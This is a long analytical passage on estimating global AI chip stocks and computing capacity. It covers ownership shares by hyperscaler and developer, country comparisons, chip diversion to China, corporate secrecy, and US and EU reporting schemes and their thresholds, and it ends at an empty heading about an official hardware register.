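Electricity statistics avoid the problem of missing sites because they cover all data centres. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put the world total at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 GW. AI's share is hard to separate from that of other work, such as storing files and processing payments, because an electricity meter measures the whole building and one building may do both. Analysts have to estimate the number of AI chips before they can estimate AI's share,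 so they can learn little about the chips from the electricity total.

Electricity use is also a poor measure of work done, because cooling, networking and power conversion continue to use electricity when the chips are idle. The think tank interface notes that European monitoring covers PUE and total electricity but not how intensively operators use their AI hardware. Grid statistics may also become less complete, because the largest proposals are for AI campuses with their own off-grid power, according to Uptime Intelligence.

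The total is still useful as an upper limit. If all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 ran constantly at full power, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year, more than 60% of what all data centres used in 2024. If total consumption rises by much less than that as the chips come into service, many of them must be idle, running below their rated power or replacing older equipment.

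## Finding out who holds the chips and where

A chip can be owned by a company from one country, used by a company from another and located in a third. Epoch AI notes that Oracle, an American company, rents AI chips to Chinese customers such as ByteDance, reportedly from data centres outside China. Most public data covers only one of ownership, use and location.

### Dividing the sales among owners

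Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing its chip sales totals among buyers. It assigns all of Google's TPUs up to the end of 2025 to Google, all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia sells many through server makers and rarely names the final buyer.

Nvidia reports the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from its largest customers, but the group of companies it counts has changed. For most of 2025 it reported that about 50% came from "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it reported that slightly over 50% came from its top five customers, which include Meta. Including Meta would have raised the earlier figure to about 60%, so the largest buyers' share fell even though the reported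 percentages are similar.

Analysts' estimates then divide the group's share among its members. For Microsoft in 2024, the steps are:

- Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Chip counts from Omdia imply about 18%.
- Data-centre products brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought nothing else, so Epoch AI puts it at 21% of data-centre revenue.
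- Hyperscalers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less per chip than other buyers. If they make up half the market, each dollar they spend buys 3% to 6% more chips than the average dollar, so 21% of the revenue buys about 22% of the chips.

Capital spending provides a rough check on estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, which is hard to believe of a company rushing to build AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for Meta to about 13%. The check doesn't work well for Google and Amazon (about 9% each), because both also spend heavily on their own chips.

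The evidence is much better for CoreWeave. It ended 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 MW, after adding 197,000 chips and 290 MW during the year. The additions work out to 1,472 watts per chip, close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI calculates for an H100 from server specifications. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power, which Epoch AI converts to about 852,000 H100e, including chips that did not yet have a building. At typical rental prices, the chips in operation would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

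Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) concludes that five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25% of the total, or 5 million H100 equivalents, almost 4 million of them in TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding chips that entered China in breach of export controls. The five hyperscalers own a smaller share of Nvidia's chips, about 60%, than of total capacity.

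Nine days after publishing these shares, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, according to its *Changelog* (2026). If the 70% came from the uncorrected data, the corrected share is about 74%.

The "Other" category holds roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity, and nobody has a full breakdown of it. Much of it probably belongs to smaller cloud companies. Nvidia reports that "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote, made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of these projects, although the name suggests state ownership.

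Epoch AI also uses "owner" loosely, to mean the company that controls the chips, even if outside investors own part of them, as at Colossus 2. Like the sales data, the ownership data leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

The assumption that Google owns every TPU stopped being accurate in 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of the newest TPUs from Broadcom, whose chief executive spoke of 1 GW of capacity for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this equals about 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, these chips would mean that Anthropic owns more computing capacity than CoreWeave did at the end of 2025.

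### How much five AI developers use

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates cover the computing capacity that five developers used, as of December 2025, for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
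| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, less than a third of the roughly 20 million sold by then. The rest includes chips awaiting installation, chips that cloud companies rent to other customers, and chips used to select which posts and advertisements people see.

The intervals differ in width because the evidence does. OpenAI disclosed its electric power. Google DeepMind disclosed nothing comparable, so Epoch AI works down from its parent company:

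- Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which an estimated 69%, or 3.4 million, were running.
- Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business.
- Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the whole.
- 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.58 million H100e.

The 35% and the 57% are largely guesswork. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's overall share could be from 32% to 67%, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the width of the interval. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. Analysts have guessed that roughly half of Meta's chips run recommendation systems, but Meta hasn't published the split.

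Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic, 1.19 million H100e, is based on a competitor's estimate. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that just over half of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips. Reported spending suggests a lower figure. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, and 42% of OpenAI's capacity would be only 730,000 H100e. The spending could still be consistent with the higher figure if most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year or if its chips were cheaper to rent.

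#### Which rankings hold

SpaceXAI was almost certainly behind OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, since the top of its interval is below the bottom of theirs. All the other pairs overlap, but some of those rankings are still fairly safe. If each developer's errors are independent and roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, the intervals imply these probabilities:

| Ranking | Approximate probability |
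|---|---|
| OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind | 60% |
| Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic | 80% |
| OpenAI ahead of Anthropic | 90% |
| Anthropic ahead of Meta Superintelligence Labs | 70% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs ahead of SpaceXAI | 95% |

The chance that OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind is therefore only slightly better than 50%. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", which is a somewhat stronger claim than a 90% probability. But the errors aren't really independent. Epoch AI converts both companies' power to chips in a similar way, so a mistake in the conversion would raise or lower both figures without changing their order. Epoch AI similarly warns that an error in the number of chips Nvidia sold would affect its ownership estimates for all the big buyers together.

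The order may also have changed since December 2025, because SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Comparing countries

Epoch AI doesn't estimate which countries the chips are in. Several other organisations measure countries' computing capacity, but they count different things.

The OECD's *AI Compute* describes a method based on cloud regions, the physical hubs from which companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing. The method uses public information to identify the large providers' regions, then classifies economies by the AI computing available there. Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Hawkins and their co-authors at Oxford University used a similar census to divide countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host cloud chips suited to training AI models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute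 deserts" host no public cloud AI chips.

Counting cloud regions shows whether a customer can rent AI chips within a country's borders, which matters to a government that wants its own laws to apply. It is a poor measure of quantity, because a region with a thousand chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also misses chips that companies don't rent out. Meta has no cloud business, so its 2.3 million H100e would not be counted.

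The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, combines figures on web servers, colocation centres and the supercomputers in the June 2025 TOP500 list. Colocation centres rent space to companies that bring their own machines, so the colocation figures exclude the data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves. The table adds Stanford HAI's count of data centres, the AI supercomputer shares from Pilz and colleagues, and Epoch AI's owner shares.

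| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 5,427 | 449 | 12 |
| Colocation centres | 26% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Colocation capacity, in megawatts | 39% | 7% | 5.6 |
| Secure internet servers | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| TOP500 systems | 175 | 47 | 3.7 |
| TOP500 computing speed | 48% | 2% | 24 |
| Performance of listed AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| AI chips, by nationality of owner | over 70% | just over 5% | about 14 |

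The American lead could be from 2.4-fold to 50-fold, depending on the measure. The server figure is the least relevant to AI because it includes a machine that hosts a shop's website but may omit a rack of AI chips with no public web page.

#### Why counting buildings misleads

Stanford HAI counts 12 times as many data centres in the United States as in China, which ranks fourth behind Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523). Measured by the performance of AI supercomputers, the American lead over China is only fivefold. China is a clear second, and Germany and the United Kingdom play marginal roles. Stanford HAI warns that its count ignores size, computing capacity and use. Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, would add one to the American total, as would a small building full of office servers.

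According to the World Bank's figures, the United States has 26% of the world's colocation centres and 39% of their capacity, while China has 11% of the centres and 7% of the capacity. The average American centre therefore has more than twice the capacity of the average Chinese one.

There isn't even a standard way to count the buildings. The American lead is 12-fold in one of the table's two counts and 2.4-fold in the other. The counts come from different data firms, and only one is limited to colocation centres.

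Chip counts can also mislead, because chips differ in speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally. Most of the Nvidia chips were H20s, which are less than half as fast as 910Bs, so Nvidia's five-to-one lead in chips shrinks to about two to one in computing capacity.

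#### Supercomputers and chip owners

The TOP500 relies on voluntary submissions, and companies with large AI clusters have little reason to take part. China has 9% of the listed systems but only 2% of their combined speed, and the World Bank thinks this understates its capacity.

Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15%, while Epoch AI puts it at just over 5%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. The first covers systems on a partial list as of March 2025, and the second covers chips legally bought or made by the end of that year. American companies bought enormous numbers of chips in between, and Epoch AI finds that China's share has fallen over time. Epoch AI's ownership data are probably the better guide to the current balance between the United States and China, because they start from nearly all the chips sold. They still have to be adjusted for chips that reached China illegally.

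### China's official totals

China's industry ministry publishes its own totals of "computing power" in exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ operations a second). In 2023 it set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025 for computing of every kind, from ordinary servers to supercomputers. By mid-2025 it reported 788 exaFLOP/s for "intelligent" computing alone, the part intended for AI. The AI figure is higher than the target for all computing because it is based on 16-bit arithmetic, while the target is based on 32-bit.

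At 16 bits, 788 exaFLOP/s is the combined speed of about 800,000 H100s. Misreading it as a 32-bit figure would give 12 million H100s, more than half of all the AI chips sold in the world by the end of 2025. The smaller number is believable because Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies had legally bought or made the equivalent of a little over 1.1 million H100s by the end of that year.

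This rough agreement doesn't verify the official total. The total adds up rated speeds, so it can include idle chips. Without a published list of the chips, owners and sites behind it, outsiders can't tell which older or slower hardware counts as "intelligent", or whether the total includes chips that entered the country against American rules. Local officials may also be tempted to overstate capacity when the central government has set a target.

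### Chips diverted past export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a substantial number have arrived anyway. There is no official count, so researchers estimate the number from court cases and journalists' investigations, then allow for chips those sources missed. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024. The table shows this estimate and two later ones in H100e, based on the comparison in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

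| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 159,000 H100e, so the larger totals come mostly from the extra year. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, builds its figure on the CNAS estimate for 2024 and uses Epoch AI's formula for H100e. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. An error in the CNAS assumptions could therefore affect all three.

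Epoch AI's interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much diversion goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks the true total is almost certainly higher, but the alleged total isn't a firm minimum, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

This uncertainty greatly affects estimates of China's capacity but has less effect on the global balance. At the median of 660,000, diverted chips make up more than a third of China's total and raise its share of the world's AI chips from just over 5% to about 9%. At the upper figure of 1.6 million, China would have obtained most of its AI computing capacity illegally, but its share would still be only about 14%, little more than half of Google's.

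### Low- and middle-income countries

Estimates are weakest for the countries with the least hardware. The World Bank reports that the United States has about 200 times as many secure servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a low-income one. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people but less than 0.1% of its colocation capacity and no TOP500 systems. The World Bank calls these findings "just indicative", and none of the three measures counts AI chips.

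Even simple figures need checking. The World Bank says in one passage that low- and middle-income countries other than China have 3% of TOP500 systems, and in another that 3% is the share of middle-income countries excluding both China and India. The countries it lists by name, including Brazil with nine systems and India with six, have at least 22 of the 500, or 4.4%. Without India the share is 3.2%, so the second version is right.

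Measures designed for AI mostly overlook these countries. By March 2025, a system needed roughly 2,000 H100s to qualify for Pilz and colleagues' list, so a country with ten clusters of 1,500 chips each would not appear on it. Epoch AI's data on chip owners have a category for China, but chips owned by companies in India, Brazil or Indonesia are grouped under "Other".

Where chips are located is also a poor guide to who can use them. A middle-income country may host chips that foreign companies own and use, and its own researchers may rent chips abroad. Trade statistics could in principle show this renting. In 2023, they show 14% of American cloud exports going to upper-middle-income countries, 2% to lower-middle-income countries, and 0% to low-income countries. But the breakdown leaves out small flows between pairs of countries, and flows to the poorest countries would be expected to be small.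 American cloud exports also came to only $8.3 billion, about 4% of the three largest providers' revenue, so much foreign use probably goes unrecorded. The amount of AI computing that people in these countries use is therefore not known even to within a factor of ten.

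## Why the data are scarce

There is no official count of the world's AI chips. Companies have good reasons to keep the numbers private, and often no single company knows both which chips a building holds and what they are used for. Governments collect a lot of data on trade and electricity, but their categories don't separate AI chips from other goods or AI from other computing.

### What companies gain from secrecy

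A company's chip purchases indicate how large a model it could train next, so competitors want to know about them. OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity in a memo to its own investors. Prices are sensitive because a buyer who knows what others pay can ask for the same discount. Early news of a building project can raise the price of land and give opponents time to organise, so some developers have public officials sign secrecy agreements. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, reports that three members of Congress have introduced a bill against agreements that keep project details from the public.

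Most data centre projects in Texas have given the state's grid operator, ERCOT, information in confidence, but few have been willing to let it be published. In 2026, on the governor's orders, ERCOT sent a survey of more than 250 questions to over 400 projects and promised to keep individual answers confidential. About 95% responded. ERCOT then asked for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By 3 December only six projects had shown any willingness, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). An ERCOT executive thought that worries about exact locations were part of the reason, so ERCOT now asks to publish the county instead of the coordinates. If few more projects agree, commercial secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than worries about location.

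Some sites are secret for security reasons, and the law often allows this. The European Union's energy reporting rules exempt data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

Companies publish figures when it helps them, for example to impress investors or sell shares, so the public record contains more about large new sites than about small or old ones. Some claims are also premature, as when Elon Musk described Colossus 2 as a 1 GW site months before it reached that size.

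### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly score of how much AI developers disclose about their main general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

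Nine of the indicators concern compute:

- the amount of calculation in the final training run, and the total including experiments
- how long the training took
- the type and amount of the main hardware, and who provided it
- the energy, carbon emissions and water that the final run used
- how the company divides its compute among teams.

Nearly all of these are about a single model. A company could earn all nine points without revealing how many chips it owns or rents in total, so even a perfect score would not make it much easier to count the world's chips.

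Some companies now disclose less than they used to. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, although it was still one of the three most transparent companies in the Index.

The 18-point fall probably exaggerates the change, because Wan and colleagues also changed the indicators and the set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entered the Index in 2025 with low scores, and without them the average would have been about 45. In 2024 every company had to submit its own report, but in 2025 the researchers collected the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so the Index partly measures willingness to cooperate.

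Comparing individual companies avoids the first problem but not the others. Amazon lost 2 points between the two editions, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral account for about 70% of the total loss, and Mistral did not submit a report in 2025. The evidence for a general decline is therefore moderate, but the evidence that Meta and OpenAI became less open is stronger because both still submitted reports.

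Another weakness is that every indicator counts equally. Disclosing a training run's water use earns as much credit as disclosing its compute, though compute matters far more for tracking AI progress.

### Machines with several companies behind them

The operator of a colocation data centre can read the electricity meter but may not know what equipment is in its tenants' racks. When the EU was preparing its reporting rules, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association arguing for the interests of its technology-company members, pointed out that operators would depend on their tenants for data on IT equipment. It asked the European Commission to give tenants until 2026 to supply the data, and questioned whether they could do so without exposing confidential information.

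Renting also splits the information about chips between their owner and their user. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 1, but only Anthropic, which rents the whole site, knows whether it is using them to train models or to answer users' questions. A law that required only owners to report would not show how chips are used, while requiring only users to report would leave out idle chips. If both have to report, the authority needs a way to match their reports so that it doesn't count the same chips twice.

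### Customs and industry codes

Most AI chips cross at least one border, since TSMC makes most of the leading designs in Taiwan, so customs records might help track them. These records use the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes that is the basis of statistics on trade in information technology, according to UNCTAD's *Trade in ICT goods statistics*. Countries share the first six digits of a code and can add their own after that.

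The code for a processor depends on the form in which it travels. The table shows American codes for four products.

| Product | Code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor (export code) | 8542.31.00.40 | Gaming chips |
| Nvidia board for mining cryptocurrency | 8473.30.1180 | Other circuit boards for computers |
| External graphics unit in its own case | 8473.30.5100 | Other computer parts |
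| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 server rack | 8471.50.0150 | Ordinary servers |

The first code comes from Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40*, a page that reproduces official classifications. The second was part of a tariff case before the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026). *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that the board is a computer part because it can't work unless connected to a machine with a central processor. The third code comes from a U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling, *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025).

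Customs records count a server rack as one unit, just as they would an office server, even though the rack can hold far more computing capacity. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) describes a rack with 18 trays of four graphics processors each, or 72 in all. At 2.53 H100e per chip, that rack has a capacity of about 182 H100e. Its declared value is a better guide to capacity than the unit count, but it also covers the cooling system, memory and networking equipment.

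Analysts who need a world figure have to use broad customs codes as stand-ins. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 8542.31 for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers, and finds that countries imported $304 billion of goods under the first code in 2023. Nvidia earned only $38.9 billion from data-centre computing products in roughly the same period. Even if all of that had crossed a border once as bare chips, it would have been 13% of the total. The rest consists of other processors and controllers, as well as chips that countries re-exported. The server code, by contrast, leaves out Nvidia's rack, which American customs puts under 8471.50.

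More detailed customs codes would solve only part of this problem, because customs officials never see a Huawei chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese data centre, or an Nvidia chip that moves from Texas to Ohio.

Industry statistics are no more specific. The US Commerce Department chose code 518 of the North American industry classification as the best fit for owners of large AI clusters. That code covers computing infrastructure, data processing, web hosting and related services, so it puts a company with 100,000 AI chips in the same category as one that hosts websites for small shops.

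### What the United States has tried to collect

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 is the closest the United States has come to a register of AI hardware. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. It also required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests.

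The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to model developers in January 2024, then proposed a permanent system that September. Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), two activities would have triggered a report:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, without sparsity, and connections faster than 300 gigabits a second.

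The two thresholds are fairly consistent, since a cluster of exactly that size, running at a third of its peak speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Companies that had passed a threshold, or planned to within six months, would have emailed the department every quarter. The department would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days.

The department thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that almost no model in use had passed 10²⁶ operations. Within a year, xAI had released Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at five times that number.

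The public would have learned very little from the rule, because the Defense Production Act, which gave the department its authority, prohibits publishing such answers unless the president decides that secrecy harms national defence. It is also unclear how much the department would have learned about chips. The order required disclosure of a cluster's total computing power but not the number or type of its chips, and all four compulsory topics for the follow-up questions were about models. In its press release, BIS, the bureau responsible for the rule, emphasised safety, reliability and cyberattacks, not the country's computing capacity.

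President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final.

In January 2025 the outgoing US administration published a framework that extended export licensing of advanced chips to the whole world, which would have given officials data on where exported chips were going. The Commerce Department told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce the framework, and on 13 March 2026 it withdrew a draft of a new rule before publication (BTW Media, *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*). A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. Licences would still have missed the chips that stay in the United States, where most of the owners are.

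#### The energy survey

Since then, most federal efforts to collect data have concerned electricity. According to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*, nobody officially counts how much power American data centres draw. A Harvard-led team spent two years on an estimate for 403 large sites, multiplying each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed level of use. The sites average 39.9 MW, so at full power they would use about 141 terawatt-hours a year. The published figure of 82 terawatt-hours implies average use of 58% of capacity. ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates* gives a range of 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, which corresponds to 48% to 70%.

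Gianluca Guidi's team could not tell how much of the electricity went to AI. Its data also end in April 2025, and Guidi told CBS News (*Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity*) that the number of large sites has more than doubled since. The government's laboratory at Berkeley doesn't have meter readings from every operator either. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of IT equipment and models how much electricity each device uses.

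The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, is trying to replace such models with measurements. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it identified 196 companies that run data centres (EIA, 2026). In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that April, the agency's head, Tristan Abbey, said the questions covered electricity consumption, on-site generators, floor area, cooling and "server metrics". The agency planned to ask different companies different subsets of these questions (EIA, 2026). Abbey also planned pilots in at least three more states, followed by a compulsory national survey.

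On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, for every data centre with at least 1 MW of IT capacity. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking 8.7 hours to prepare, and would publish only totals. The first survey would take place in 2027 and cover 2026. The notice doesn't list the questions or make clear whether companies will have to answer, although Abbey's letter suggests that they will. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The survey's "server metrics" could include the number of AI chips, but nothing so far indicates that they will.

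The 1,400 responses are far fewer than the 5,427 American data centres in Stanford HAI's count. Many of the missing sites must be smaller than 1 MW, and their omission matters little for AI because a site that small can power fewer than 700 H100s.

商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists two other measures that depend on electricity. Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing energy form. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to register customers with a load of 50 MW or more. Utilities file these reports, so a data centre's tenants can't delay them. But a utility knows how much electricity a customer uses, not which chips use it, so a factory with a 50 MW load would look much the same as a data centre.

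The Texas audit is broader than any federal survey, with questions on water, tax breaks and effects on neighbours. KEDT reports that ERCOT planned to finish it by 10 December and present the findings a week later. It will publish totals, plus the individual answers of projects that agree. Regulators won't name the projects that refuse, so readers won't know which sites are missing.

### What the European Union collects

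The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires every data centre with more than 500 kW of installed IT power to report annually on energy, sustainability, IT equipment and data traffic, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data centre association (EUDCA). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) contains the detailed rules. Most EU countries had not yet written the directive into national law when the first deadline arrived in September 2024. The regulation applied anyway, so operators in those countries had to report directly to the Commission, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024).

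About 770 data centres took part in the first round of EU reporting, or 36% of those that should have reported, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Reporting was new, and the Commission had not yet opened the reporting platform or issued guidance less than a month before the deadline, according to a law-firm note that Publicnow (2024) republished in August. Participation may well have improved since.

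If the share of data centres that report rises from 36% to 72%, total reported electricity use could double even if no new ones were built. Researchers will have to compare the same sites from year to year until participation levels off. The 36% is also a share of buildings, and the share of capacity could be quite different if large operators were more likely to comply.

The European Commission publishes data-centre indicators only as totals and averages, and the required data on IT equipment don't include the number or model of AI chips. The reporting scheme can show whether Europe's data centres are becoming more efficient, which is its purpose. The European Commission (2025) describes the lack of actual consumption data as a fundamental problem for evaluating data centres.

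The efficiency label for data centres that the European Commission proposed in 2026 will not help much with counting chips either. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the draft regulation for ignoring the efficiency of the IT equipment. The law firm Philip Lee notes that the Commission may consider indicators for the equipment's energy performance in a review due by March 2029.

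The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record, for each model, how much computation they used for training, how long the training took, and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must give these records to the authorities on request but don't have to publish them. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model counts as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A developer whose model reaches this threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks.

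The AI Act gives European officials a figure for the computing used to train a single model, which outsiders usually have to estimate. But a developer may use most of its chips for experiments or for serving customers, which this figure doesn't cover. The law also doesn't require developers to report who owns the hardware or where it is, and much of it is outside Europe.

### Thresholds in different units

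Authorities have no agreed unit for the size of a computing site, so each has chosen its own. The table converts four thresholds into numbers of chips, using 1.45 kW of IT power for an H100 and 2.09 kW for a GB200. For the 50 MW register, it also uses an assumed ratio of 1.2 between a site's total power and its IT power.

| Measure | Threshold | H100s | GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of IT power | 340 | 240 |
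| Proposed EIA survey | 1 MW of IT power | 690 | 480 |
| US register of large loads | 50 MW of total power | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| 2024 US rule, at 8 bits | 10²⁰ operations/s | 51,000 | 20,000 |
| 2024 US rule, at 16 bits | 10²⁰ operations/s | 101,000 | 40,000 |

The last two rows are for the same rule. The Commerce Department excluded sparsity and stated that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Leaving either point unclear could have caused a twofold disagreement. But it didn't specify the precision, so an owner of 70,000 H100s would have been over the threshold at 8 bits and under it at 16. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the higher, 8-bit speed, though the owner might have argued for 16 bits based on the words "for AI training".

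A threshold set in operations per second also covers smaller sites as chips improve. At 8-bit precision, a cluster needs 51,000 H100s to reach the threshold but only 20,000 GB200s. The number of chips needed to reach a threshold set in megawatts changes much less, but computing capacity per megawatt keeps growing, so two sites listed with the same power in an electricity register can differ threefold in computing capacity.

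The press also confuses units. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article gives the Harvard-led estimate as 82 terawatts, a rate of energy use, but the text correctly gives it as 82 terawatt-hours, an amount of energy. By that estimate, the 403 sites drew about 9.4 gigawatts on average, so the headline is too high by a factor of 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

### Are private estimates good enough?

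One view is that the scarcity of data matters less than it used to, because private researchers' estimates are now good enough. Their totals for Nvidia's chips, measured in H100 equivalents, came within 7% of the company's own, and even a twofold error in estimating the world's stock of computing capacity would move a forecast by less than a year. Official schemes have not done better so far. The EU's scheme is legally binding, but it got reports from 36% of the data centres it covers, while Epoch AI's list of sites includes an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments also use private work. The Commerce Department cited Epoch AI in 2024 when it claimed that virtually no model exceeded its threshold.

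The opposing view is that these estimates rest on disclosures that companies can stop at any time. AI21 Labs did stop, and Meta's and OpenAI's falling scores in the Transparency Index show that large developers can also become less open. Estimates can be badly wrong when there are no disclosures to check them against. Epoch AI overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by a factor of 1.8, and found out only because Amazon chose to announce the figure.

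The risk of losing a source of data depends on whether the disclosure is compulsory. Nvidia and Broadcom must publish their revenue because they are listed companies, and American data centres will still need air quality permits for their generators, so those sources are fairly safe. Executives' remarks about which chips sold best are voluntary, and so are OpenAI's figures for its electric power. SpaceX had to file a prospectus to sell shares, but that doesn't oblige it to keep publishing chip numbers for each new phase of Colossus 2.

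Losing the voluntary disclosures would hurt some estimates much more than others. If Nvidia's executives stopped saying how much revenue came from each generation of chips, for example, the estimate of the world total would become less precise but still be useful. Ten billion dollars of revenue would represent about 400,000 H100e if it all came from H100s, and 680,000 if it all came from B200s. Researchers would know that the true figure lay between the two, and could narrow the range with evidence on production.

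Estimates for individual developers would lose more accuracy. Without OpenAI's power figures, for example, Epoch AI would have to use reported cloud spending instead. Private estimates are good enough to track the growth of the world's computing capacity, but not to show how much a particular company is using this month or whether it has moved chips from serving customers to training a new model.

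## Setting up an official register of AI hardware

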